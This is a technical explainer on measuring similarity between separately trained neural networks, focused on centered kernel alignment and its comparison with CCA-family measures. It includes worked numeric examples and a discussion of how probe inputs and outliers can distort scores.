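# Methods for measuring similarity between independently trained models

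## What it means to compare two trained models

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using a table of adjustable numbers called weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. The last layer produces the output, such as a label for an image or a probability for each possible next word. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them over many examples. Two networks trained separately end up with different weights almost everywhere, even when they do the same task equally well. Comparing them means measuring how similar they are, either in how their layers represent the same inputs or in the answers and mistakes they produce.

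Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) posed the question early in *Convergent Learning* and tried to answer it by comparing individual neurons. Many methods have followed. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025) define 53 of them in their survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, and complain that researchers have rarely tested more than a handful against each other.

Whether two models make the same mistakes matters in practice, because people often use a second model as a backup or checker for the first, and it helps only when it is right and the first is wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 language models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the wrong options. A model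 that grades another's work will mark such a shared mistake as correct. Asking more models does not help much either. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of 15 small models making rough numerical estimates, the errors of different models correlated at 0.591. By the usual formula, n estimates whose errors correlate at ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so thirty estimates were equivalent to 1.65. For the better-known models GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) puts the average correlation between forecasting errors at 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 for people in a crowd.

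### From a layer to a table

To look inside two models, a researcher picks a fixed set of n *probe inputs*, the same pictures or sentences for both, and runs them through each network. At a chosen layer, every input produces one number per unit (or neuron) of that layer. These numbers are the unit's activations, and the list of them for one input is the model's *representation* of that input. Stacking the lists gives a table with n rows, one per probe input, and d columns, one per unit. The number d is the layer's *width*. (Some layers produce a grid of numbers per input instead of a list, and researchers usually flatten the grid first.)

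A *representational measure* takes two such tables and returns one number. The rows line up, since row 5 in both tables belongs to the same probe input. The columns are the difficulty. Here are two invented tables for three probe inputs and two models, each with a layer of width 2:

| Probe input | Model A, unit 1 | Model A, unit 2 | Model B, unit 1 | Model B, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 5 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
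| dog | 5 | 5 | −1 | 7 |
| truck | 0 | 10 | −8 | 6 |

No column of B resembles a column of A, but the distances between inputs are the same in both models: 5 from cat to dog, 7.1 from dog to truck, and 11.2 from cat to truck. Model B's points are model A's points rotated by about 53 degrees, so the three inputs form the same triangle. Whether the two models are "the same" depends on whether a rotation counts as a difference.

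### Why the columns cannot be matched

The order of units in a layer is arbitrary. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) explains that, for the layers common in language models, shuffling the units along with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. If the initial weights are shuffled this way and everything else is fixed, ordinary training produces the same final network with its units shuffled. So unit 7 of one model has no more to do with unit 7 of another than with unit 300. If the layers differ in width, their units can't be paired one-to-one, and if the networks differ in depth, there is no predetermined match between their layers.

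Li, Yosinski and colleagues searched for the best pairing of neurons between models, matching them first one to one, then one to many, then many to many. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, correlated every pair of neurons across five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points, using 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They found that only 1 to 5% of neurons had a counterpart that consistently responded to the same inputs. Anything else those models share must be in combinations of neurons, so most measures compare how the rows (inputs) lie relative to one another instead of matching columns (neurons).

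Every representational measure therefore has to treat some changes to a table as making no difference. A change that leaves the score alone is an *invariance* of the measure. Klabunde and colleagues list six kinds that researchers commonly consider, writing R for the table:

| Change | What it does to R | Distances between rows | Angles between rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | reorders the columns | same | same |
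| Orthogonal transformation | rotates or reflects all rows together (R → RQ, with QᵀQ = I) | same | same |
| Isotropic scaling | multiplies every entry by one positive number | all scale by that number | same |
| Translation | adds the same list to every row | same | can change |
| Invertible linear map | R → RA, for any invertible A | can change | can change |
| Affine map | an invertible linear map plus a translation | can change | can change |

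Researchers disagree about how far down this table a measure should go. The argument for ignoring every invertible linear map is that the next layer begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix, so it can undo the map without changing what the network computes. Suppose model B's second unit gave values ten times larger (40, 70 and 60). The next layer could divide by ten and lose nothing. But cat would now lie 22.8 from truck and 30.3 from dog, so its nearest neighbor would have switched from dog to truck. The two versions are therefore equal to someone who cares about what later layers could extract, but not to someone who cares about how the layer groups its inputs.

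Kornblith and colleagues, who in 2019 introduced centered kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used score for how far two models agree on the similarities among all pairs of inputs, also object on mathematical grounds to ignoring all invertible linear maps. When a layer has more units than there are probe inputs, some invertible linear map will turn almost any table of activations into any other, so a measure that ignores all such maps gives nearly every pair a perfect score. Linear maps in general also affect training, while rotations do not. They therefore chose to ignore only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), however, starts from how far a model's outputs determine its internal representations, which makes invariance to linear maps the natural choice. The paper describes whether a similar theory holds for CKA as an open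 question. Sometimes a measure should not ignore even rotations. If someone has built a space so that one axis runs from "dark" to "bright", rotating the space destroys that axis's meaning.

### Inside and outside

A *behavioral measure*, which Klabunde and colleagues call a functional measure, compares models using only their outputs. This avoids most of the problems above because output columns have fixed meanings. On a multiple-choice test, for example, the first column is option A for both models. A behavioral measure therefore should not be invariant to the order of columns. If it were, it would find no difference between a model that is always certain of A and one that is always certain of B.

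The two kinds of comparison also require different access to the models. Comparing activations requires the weights, or a developer willing to share the activations. Most behavioral measures require only the ability to send in questions and collect answers, though some also use the probabilities of the answers or a key of correct ones. Model stitching, which joins the early layers of one model to the late layers of another through a small trained connection, does not fit neatly into either kind, because it judges outputs but requires both sets of weights. As a result, outsiders can compare the mistakes of GPT-4o and Gemini but not their hidden layers, and nearly everything known about how similar models are internally comes from models with public weights.

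If two models give very different outputs, at least one layer must also differ, unless the difference arises only in the final step. Models with similar outputs can still have dissimilar internals. A high representational similarity score does not guarantee similar outputs, because the measure may be insensitive to a difference that affects them.

### How separate is "separately trained"?

The word "independent" covers several different situations. Zhu and colleagues use a narrow definition, under which two models are independent if they started from separate random weights, even if they learned from identical data or one learned by imitating the other's outputs. This suits their purpose of tracing where a model's weights came from, but it is a poor guide to whether one model can usefully check another.

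The smallest difference in training between two models is a change of random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compares ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, all trained with the same text collection, code and settings. Accuracy was mostly stable across seeds, but individual answers varied more. On two science tests, agreement between seeds settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These models are very small by current standards, but the results show that using the same text, code and settings does not produce identical models.

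Models can also differ in their training data or architecture. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of networks with the same architecture and varied the overlap between their datasets from none to complete. CKA rose with the overlap in nearly all their image and text experiments. It also rose when both networks saw identical images and only the labels were changed to make the two tasks more alike. Kim and colleagues compared 349 public models and measured how often pairs agreed when both were wrong, which was roughly 40% of the time at baseline. Sharing a base architecture was associated with about 8 percentage points more agreement, and sharing a developer with about 7.

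Models from different developers are often less independent than they seem. Li, Vu and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama and Google's PaLM all trained on parts of Common Crawl, a huge scrape of the web, as well as on Wikipedia and collections of books. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers know of no publicly stated link between the two models.

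Some models with separate names share an ancestor, and anyone who has their weights can test for this. Zhu and colleagues correctly flagged all 69 related pairs among 210 pairs of models. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2, and traced the layers of Llama 3.2's 3-billion-parameter model to the larger Llama 3.1 model that Meta had cut down to make it. Without weights, outsiders depend on what companies disclose. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (2026) reports in *OpenAI亲儿子反水，认中国模型做「赛博义父」* that Harvey, an American legal AI company, built its model Tenet by further training Kimi K3, an open model from China's Moonshot. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes a run of such launches by prominent US developers. A law firm that checked Tenet's work with Kimi K3 would largely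 be using the same model for both tasks, even though the vendors differ.

### What every score takes for granted

Four decisions stand behind any similarity score, and papers do not always state them.

Similarity measures differ in the relation they compare. Some compare the distances among all the inputs, some compare the identity of each input's nearest neighbors, and others test how accurately one model's activations predict the other's. Prediction can be asymmetric. Model A's activations may predict model B's very well while B's predict A's poorly, as the neuroscientist Alex Williams notes in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*. Williams recommends reporting several measures.

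The choice of probe inputs can matter more than the choice of measure. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) scored 27 ways of representing speech, most of them neural networks, by how well their distances between vowels correlated with the known acoustic distances in fifteen languages. Trained speech models beat simple sound-frequency features, which involve no learning, by 0.0545. Using a different set of the same number of vowels changed that gap by 0.146 on average. No choice of invariance solves this problem, because the researcher chooses the inputs before there are any representations to compare.

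Researchers must also choose which layers to compare. Comparing every layer of one model with every layer of the other is the most complete approach but takes the most compute, so many studies compare only the second-to-last layers. Some report the score for the best-matching pair of layers, which is slightly inflated because the pair was chosen for its high score.

Finally, a similarity score needs a baseline. Li, Vu and colleagues concede that nobody has established what CKA value counts as strong, so a score of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 does not necessarily mean moderate resemblance. Khaous and Wisniewski addressed this by also scoring controls. On their scale, networks with random, untrained weights scored 0.50 and a network trained only on images scored 0.33, compared with 0.90 for the trained speech models and 0.85 for the frequency features. These scores are more informative when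 rescaled so that the untrained networks are at 0% and a perfect match is at 100%, which puts the trained models at about 80% and the features at about 71%.

### High similarity is not convergence

*Convergence* is the claim that similarity between separately trained models rises as they become larger or more capable. A rise in similarity score from 0.1 to 0.2 would be convergence even though the models remain mostly unlike, whereas a score of 0.6 for both small and large models would be high similarity without convergence. Kim and colleagues found evidence of convergence in behavior. More accurate pairs of models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for shared developers and architectures. The best-known claim about convergence in models' internals is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that models approach a common representation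 as they grow and take on more tasks.

A trend needs more care than a single score because everything else has to stay constant while the models change. Bigger models usually have wider layers, and Klabunde and colleagues show that, for at least one common measure, the score between two random tables changes with width. Scores can therefore rise with model size for that reason alone. Even a real trend may be narrow, because an increase in one score does not mean that every aspect of the representations is converging, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out. A claim of convergence therefore has to name the relation that the measure preserves.

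## How centered kernel alignment compares two models

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares rows, so it doesn't need to match columns. For each model, it records how similar each probe input is to every other. This gives two tables of the same shape, and CKA measures how well they agree. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) defined the score as a way to choose similarity functions for learning algorithms. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) applied it to the layers of neural networks.

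### Building the score

The calculation starts by centering each column, which means subtracting the column's average over the probe inputs. In the cat, dog and truck example from the previous section, model A's two units average 3.33 and 5, so cat's representation changes from (5, 0) to (1.67, −5). The two models' centered tables, X and Y, both have n rows, but their widths can differ.

The next step is to take the dot product of every pair of rows in X, multiplying matching entries and adding the results. These dot products form an n-by-n table, K = XXᵀ. The same operation on Y gives L = YYᵀ. An entry is positive when two inputs differ from the average input in roughly the same direction, and negative when they differ in roughly opposite directions. Model B is a rotated copy of model A, so its table is identical to A's. The table changes if the values of B's second unit become ten times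 larger:

| Pair of inputs | Models A and B | Model B, unit 2 times ten |
|---|---|---|
| cat–cat | 27.8 | 302.8 |
| dog–dog | 2.8 | 178.8 |
| truck–truck | 36.1 | 47.1 |
| cat–dog | 2.8 | −217.2 |
| cat–truck | −30.6 | −85.6 |
| dog–truck | −5.6 | 38.4 |

Now multiply each entry of K by the matching entry of L and add up all n² products. (Pairs of different inputs count twice, since cat–dog and dog–cat each have an entry.) This sum is the inner product ⟨K, L⟩, and it is large when the same pairs of inputs have large entries in both tables. For the two columns above it is 14,203. That number means little alone, because it would grow if either model simply had larger activations. So the last step divides it by the sizes of the two tables, where the size ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

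CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ × ‖L‖)

In the example, CKA is 14,203 / (63.5 × 487.7), or 0.46. Models A and B score exactly 1. *SOTAlign* (2026) notes that CKA is a cosine similarity. If each centered table is written as a list of n² numbers, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two lists.

There is an equivalent formula that never builds the n-by-n tables:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

XᵀY has one entry for every pair of units, one from each model, which reflects how strongly the two units rise and fall together over the probe inputs. In the example, its four entries are 30, −16.7, −55 and 100, and their squares also add up to 14,203. The formulas agree because ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ is the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of XXᵀYYᵀ, and moving a factor from one end of a product to the other leaves its trace unchanged. Using XᵀY usually takes less computation. With 10,000 probe inputs and layers of 512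 units, K has 100 million entries and XᵀY has about 262,000. CKA cannot be negative because its numerator is a sum of squares, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality keeps it from exceeding 1.

Cortes and colleagues show that leaving out centering can spoil the result. In their example, half the data points sit at −1 and half at +1, and each point's label equals its position. They compute one table of similarities from the labels and another from the positions, then add 1 to every entry in the second table. This is equivalent to adding a unit that gives the same output for every input. That unit carries no information, but it lowers the uncentered score between the two tables to 0.707, while the centered score is 1. On a real dataset called Splice, they compared the alignment of various similarity functions with the accuracy each one gave. The correlation was 0.95 with centering and −0.45 without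 it.

### Linear and RBF kernels

The word "kernel" refers to the function that scores the similarity of two inputs. A kernel takes two representations and returns the dot product they would have after some mapping into another space, often a much larger one, without ever computing the mapping. The linear kernel is the plain dot product, with no mapping at all, and it gives the two formulas above. The other common choice is the Gaussian or radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

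k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

The RBF kernel's value is 1 for identical representations and falls toward 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs. In model A, with σ at 0.4 times the median distance of 7.1, the similarity is 0.21 for cat and dog, 0.04 for dog and truck, and 0.0004 for cat and truck. Any pair farther apart than cat and truck would also get practically 0, so a narrow RBF kernel mostly reflects which inputs are close together, not how far apart the distant ones are.

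RBF CKA replaces the dot products in K and L with kernel values and centers each table directly, by subtracting the row average and column average from every entry and adding back the average of the whole table. Alvarez (2026), in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, explains that this is the same as subtracting the average representation in the mapped space, and that it leaves all distances there unchanged.

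RBF and linear CKA converge at large bandwidths. When the bandwidth σ is much greater than the distances between inputs, the exponential is nearly a straight line, so the similarity of two inputs is close to 1 minus a multiple of their squared distance. Centering removes the 1, and normalization removes the multiple. Alvarez reports that the remaining difference between RBF and linear CKA shrinks in proportion to 1/σ². Kornblith and colleagues found that the two kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments and used the linear one by default.

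### What changes the score and what does not

Alvarez also proves that the centered table of dot products equals −½ times the centered table of squared distances. Linear CKA therefore depends only on the distances between inputs, so rotations, reflections, shifts and reorderings of the units leave it unchanged. Uniform scaling multiplies every entry of K by the same number, which normalization cancels. RBF CKA is unaffected by uniform scaling only if σ scales with the data, as it does when researchers set it from the median distance.

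General invertible linear maps do change the score. Multiplying one unit by ten is such a map, and it lowered the example's score from 1 to 0.46. Replacing model B's second unit with a hundred identical copies of it would give exactly the dot products in the table's last column and the same score of 0.46. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) lists unequal scaling, duplicated units and redundant features among the reasons two models can match exactly, by that paper's definition, without a high linear CKA.

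### The case against canonical correlation analysis

Before 2019 the leading alternative was canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which ignores all of those changes. CCA finds the weighted sum of one model's units and the weighted sum of the other's that correlate best over the probe inputs. It then finds the best pair of sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and repeats this until it runs out of units. The score is the average of the correlations, or of their squares. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, defend CCA with the argument from the previous section, that the next layer applies a linear map anyway. In their experiments, a version of CCA showed that networks trained on correct labels were more alike than networks that memorized random ones, a difference that plain distance measures missed.

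Kornblith and colleagues prove the objection from the previous section, that a measure which ignores every invertible linear map gives nearly every pair of models a perfect score once a layer has at least as many units as there are probe inputs. Each unit's column is a list of n numbers, one per probe input. If n of the columns are independent, weighted sums of them can produce any list of n numbers, including every column of another model's table. The weights can always be chosen so that the map is invertible, which the proof does by padding both tables with extra rows until they are square. So if X and Y both have n independent columns, some invertible A gives XA = Y. A measure that ignores A must therefore give X and Y the same score against any third table. If the third table is X itself, Y must score as high against X as X does against itself, which is a perfect score.

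Centering removes one dimension, so a width of n − 1 is enough for centered tables, and the models in the three-input example are already that wide. Suppose a model C represents cat as (0, 0), dog as (9, 1) and truck as (1, 0). It puts cat next to truck and dog far from both, whereas model A puts cat closest to dog and farthest from truck. The CKA between A and C is 0.05. But C's first unit is exactly 3.4 times A's first unit plus 1.8 times A's second, minus 17, and C's second unit is 0.4 times A's first plus 0.2 times A's second, minus 2, so CCA gives the pair a perfect 1.

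Adding probe inputs would fix this, but Kornblith and colleagues point out that some image networks have layers with more units than their training set has images, so a meaningful score could require more examples than training did. Their other objection applies at any number of inputs. Networks trained from different random starts tend to share their large principal components, the directions along which the representations vary most, and these largely determine which inputs lie close together. But CCA gives two networks that match only in those directions the same score as two that match only in the smallest components.

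Written in terms of principal components, the two measures differ only in their weights. Let uᵢ be the pattern of one model's i-th component across the probe inputs, vⱼ the pattern of the other's j-th component, and λᵢ and μⱼ the variances they account for, up to a common factor. With d the smaller width:

CCA (mean squared) = Σ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / d

Linear CKA = Σ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² × √Σμⱼ²)

CCA counts every component equally. CKA weights each overlap by the variance on both sides. Two refinements of CCA move part of the way toward such weighting, and two other measures compare geometry without CCA:

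| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| CCA | Average correlation between the best-matching weighted sums of units from the two models |
| SVCCA (singular vector CCA) | CCA after dropping each model's smallest principal components, usually keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance |
| PWCCA (projection-weighted CCA) | CCA with each correlation weighted by how much of the first model's activations it accounts for |
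| RSA (representational similarity analysis) | Correlation between the two models' tables of similarities, or distances, between inputs |
| Procrustes distance | The difference that remains between the two tables of activations after the best possible rotation of one onto the other |

RSA comes from neuroscience and is a family of measures, since the researcher chooses both how to compare two inputs and how to compare the two models' tables of those comparisons. Linear CKA amounts to RSA with squared distances, centered tables, and cosine similarity to compare the tables.

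### The layer-matching test

To choose between the measures by experiment, Kornblith and colleagues needed a case where the right answer was known. They trained ten networks with the same ten-layer architecture from different random starts on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another. A good measure, they reasoned, should pick the layer at the same depth. They repeated the exercise with ten Transformer encoders, the type of network behind modern language models, which they had trained to translate English into German. Each encoder had twelve sublayers, and the researchers took activations at four different points within each one. The table gives the percentage of layers that each measure matched correctly, with the lowest and highest of the four results for Transformers:

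| Measure | Image networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| Linear CKA without normalization | 22.2 | not reported |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |
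| RBF CKA, σ = 0.2 of median distance | 80.6 | 70.5–76.5 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 of median distance | 99.1 | 89.1–98.1 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.8 of median distance | 99.3 | 80.8–95.8 |

The linear regression score is the share of one layer's variance that the other layer's units can predict. The image networks had nine layers to choose from, excluding the final output layer, so random guessing would be right about 11% of the time. PWCCA did no better than chance, and CCA's mean correlation did far worse. CKA was right 99.3% of the time, but only 22.2% without normalization.

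The theorem cannot directly explain CCA's failure, because no layer of these networks had more than 16,384 units and the comparison used CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. CCA more likely failed because it ignores how much variance each direction explains, and perhaps also because wide layers tend to produce high correlations by chance.

CKA's advantage disappears on Transformers. Every measure did better than the 8% expected from guessing, but plain CCA matched more sublayers than linear CKA at three of the four points. Conditions favored CCA, since the encoders produced 75,804 token representations and all their layers have the same width. The result most often cited in CKA's favor comes from small image networks, while most of today's language models are Transformers.

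PWCCA's good results on Transformers also depend on the test setup. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) compared pairs of BERT language models (an early Transformer) that differed only in random seed. It also measured distances between layers of the same model, which Kornblith and colleagues did not do. By PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was farther from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own network. This would mean that a new random seed changes a model more than passing through several layers does. CKA could distinguish the other model's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the same network.

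Both tests assume that layers at the same depth should be the most alike, which is plausible but not certain. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) tested 24 measures on six criteria, such as whether a measure can separate models trained on correct labels from models trained on random ones, or whether its scores track how often two models' predictions differ. No measure was best in every case. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for models of graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other).

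### What a high score means

A high linear CKA means that, on these probe inputs, pairs with a large dot product in one model also have a large dot product in the other. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) studies a close relative of CKA that measures the distance between the two centered tables instead of the angle. It cites earlier work showing that this distance equals the average difference between the signals that linear decoders would read out of the two models, over randomly chosen tasks. If K and L are first scaled to size 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × CKA. So when CKA is near 1, a decoder for a typical task would get nearly the same signal from either model, up to an overall scale.

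An average over tasks can hide large differences on a particular task. Because CKA weights components by variance on both sides, a few large ones can determine the score. If a layer has one component of variance 10 and ten of variance 1, deleting the ten small ones removes half the total variance, but the CKA between the original and what is left is still 0.95. Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and found that CKA didn't show a bigger change than a new random seed produces until 97% of the components were gone. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier that used the layer to tell positive from negative movie reviews had dropped from 80% to 63%, where 50% is guessing. Procrustes distance passed the same threshold with about 85% of the components gone and accuracy at 70%, and PWCCA with about 55% gone and accuracy at 75%.

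Small components can matter for behavior too. Ding and colleagues compared 100 BERT models that shared the same pretraining but were fine-tuned with different random seeds. The models did about equally well on ordinary test questions, but their accuracy on a set of deliberately misleading ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. CKA differences had a rank correlation of 0.46 with those gaps in accuracy, compared with 0.55 for Procrustes distance and 0.57 for PWCCA. When the seeds for both pretraining and fine-tuning varied, no measure had a correlation above 0.24 with accuracy differences on two other difficult test sets.

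Other evidence has confirmed some findings made with CKA. When Kornblith and colleagues made an image network deeper by repeating its layers eight times, its accuracy fell. CKA showed that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one, which suggested that they were adding little. The researchers then trained a separate classifier on each layer, and accuracy stopped improving before the halfway point of the network.

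The score also depends on the choice and number of inputs. A few outliers can dominate K and L, and with few inputs the usual formula gives inflated scores, even for unrelated models. Xiong and colleagues prove that no formula can estimate CKA from a sample without any bias, though corrected versions reduce the error.

CKA can be low even when both models contain the same signal in full. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) analyzes two models that are identical except that one also has many units carrying strong random noise. If the shared signal occupies k directions and there are n probe inputs, CKA falls to at most about √(k/n). With a signal in 10 directions and 1,000 inputs, this limit is 0.1.

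## How the choice of inputs can decide a CKA score

A CKA score describes two models on one particular set of probe inputs, and a single input can determine most of it. The simplest case is a layer with one unit. XᵀY is then a single number, and linear CKA becomes the squared correlation between the two models' units over the probe inputs. Suppose model A places five inputs at 0, 1, 3, 7 and 12, and model B is identical except that it places the third input at 103:

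| Input | A | A minus its mean (4.6) | B | B minus its mean (24.6) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −4.6 | 0 | −24.6 | 113.16 |
| 2 | 1 | −3.6 | 1 | −23.6 | 84.96 |
| 3 | 3 | −1.6 | 103 | 78.4 | −125.44 |
| 4 | 7 | 2.4 | 7 | −17.6 | −42.24 |
| 5 | 12 | 7.4 | 12 | −12.6 | −93.24 |

The products add up to −62.8. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 97.2 for A and 7,777.2 for B, so

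CKA = (−62.8)² / (97.2 × 7,777.2) = 3,944 / 755,944 = 0.005

With the third input at 3 in both models, the score would be 1. The other four inputs have the same values in both models, but the score still falls because each input counts by its squared distance from the mean. In A, the third input contributes 2.56 of the 97.2, or less than 3%. In B, it contributes 6,147 of the 7,777, or 79%, and it shifts the mean so far that the other four inputs all lie on the same side of it. Most of the variation in B's unit is now the difference between the third input and the other four, which accounts for little of the variation in A's unit.

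An outlier can also push the score up. Suppose a third model, C, places the five inputs at 7, 0, 103, 12 and 1. On the four ordinary inputs, the CKA between B and C is 0.002. Including the third input, the outlier, raises it to 0.97.

### Moving inputs on purpose

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how far such a change can lower the score in general. They split the inputs into two groups and move one group a distance c in any single direction. As c grows, the linear CKA between the original representations and the altered ones approaches

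ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖² / (average ‖x‖²) × √D

Here ρ is the share of inputs in one of the groups (either group gives the same answer), and m is that group's average representation before the move, after centering. The average ‖x‖² is the mean squared length of all the centered representations. D is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², which estimates how many directions the variance is spread over. For the five-input example, the limit is 0.25 × 2.56/19.44 × 1, or 0.033. The score of 0.005 is below this limit because the correlation passes through zero before approaching it, when the third input reaches 63.75. With more inputs, one outlier can lower the score further. For one input of average length among 10,000, in a layer with D = 100, the limit is about 0.001.

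A network's representations can shift without changing its output, because the next layer ignores movement orthogonal to its weights. Davari and colleagues tested this on a nine-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. They took the representations of 10,000 training images just before the output layer and fitted a linear classifier that was about 91% accurate. Then they moved all the images of one class in a direction that crossed none of the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and altered representations soon dropped to 0, although the same classifier was more than 90% accurate on both. Moving a single image also lowered the score drastically, but the image had to move a long way.

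The researchers then trained the network further to keep its original outputs while producing a chosen set of CKA scores between its own layers. The original network had an accuracy of 85.9%. Accuracy was 85.4% after they raised the CKA between the first and last layers, 85.5% after they raised it between all layers, and 85.4% after they lowered it between all layers. They also made the heatmap of layer-by-layer scores resemble a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, with accuracy between 85.3% and 85.7%. The three networks with raised or lowered scores did about as well as the original on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images, averaging 65.5% to 66.0%, compared with 66.0% for the original. In one of the three, training had moved part of a single class away from all the other images, the same change as in the earlier example, although no one had specified it.

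These experiments show that CKA can change without a matching change in accuracy, but not how often this happens. Ordinary training does not optimize for a CKA score, and Davari and colleagues say that the changes they studied may never occur in many applications. They are more concerned about comparisons of public models whose training nobody has controlled or documented. The experiments also altered scores between layers of one network rather than between two networks, though the formula is the same in both cases.

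CKA can also be high without any manipulation. In the same study, the early layers of a normally trained network had high CKA scores with those of a network that had memorized random labels and with those of an untrained network. Yet the filters in those layers looked very different, and their features were not equally useful to linear classifiers trained on them.

### Dominant inputs in trained networks

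Outliers also arise naturally. Earlier work had found that in networks very large for their training set, long runs of consecutive layers look nearly identical by linear CKA. Researchers call this a block structure because it appears as a bright square in a heatmap of the scores. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced it to a small group of images. In the layers of a block, the first principal component explains most of the variance. When its share is close to 1, CKA is roughly the squared cosine between the two layers' first components, and the other components hardly affect the score. Most test images had small values on the first component, but a few had values orders of magnitude above the median.

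The images in this small group looked alike. They had blue backgrounds for one 164-layer network and white backgrounds for another with the same architecture but a different random seed. A plain blue image activated the first network even more strongly than the photographs did, but a plain white image did not. Leaving out the 10% of images with the largest values removed the blocks in all three networks examined, and in one of them leaving out 1% was enough.

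The images that dominate a layer's first principal component raise CKA scores between layers of one network, but they differ from seed to seed, so they lower the scores between separately trained networks. Nguyen and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on any first component that explained more than 20% of a layer's variance. The blocks of similar layers disappeared, and networks from different seeds became more similar by CKA. Accuracy rose slightly, from 94.3% to 94.4% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and from 74.1% to 75.1% for a 218-layer network on CIFAR-100. Some of the dissimilarity between the original networks therefore came from which background color each one happened to react to. This is a real difference, but few people who saw a low score would guess that it was the cause.

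Nguyen and colleagues studied image networks with small training sets and left language models to future work, but the same problem could arise there. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports abnormally large activations on the token that starts a text and on tokens with little meaning, such as periods. These activations occur in a few fixed units and persist from the early layers through the middle ones. If a researcher gives every token its own row, those tokens could have the same effect as the input at 103. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) reports a different pattern in many modern language models, where a few units take extreme values for most inputs and help the model predict common words. Centering removes the constant part of these units' values, but the remaining variation can still outweigh that of the other units. Neither 2025 paper computed CKA,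 so the size of the effect on published scores is unknown.

### Dominant directions and added noise

The extra weight that CKA gives to high-variance directions, described in the previous section, can distort the score even if no single input stands out. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, replaced one principal component of a dataset with random noise of the same variance. They showed that the CKA between the original and the altered version is about

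1 − λₖ² / Σλᵢ²

where λₖ is the variance of the replaced component. If a dataset has two components, with 80% and 20% of the variance, replacing the smaller one with noise leaves a CKA of 0.94. The angular Procrustes score, which rescales Procrustes distance so that 1 is a perfect match, falls to 0.59 for the same change.

Cloos and colleagues also started from random numbers and adjusted them until their similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains was close to 1. In one set of recordings, the monkeys had to judge either the color or the motion of moving dots. Even when CKA was near its maximum, a decoder identified which task a monkey was doing less accurately from the artificial data than from the real recordings. The score needed for good decoding also varied by dataset. An angular Procrustes score above 0.5 could be enough for one set of recordings, while another required more than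 0.8.

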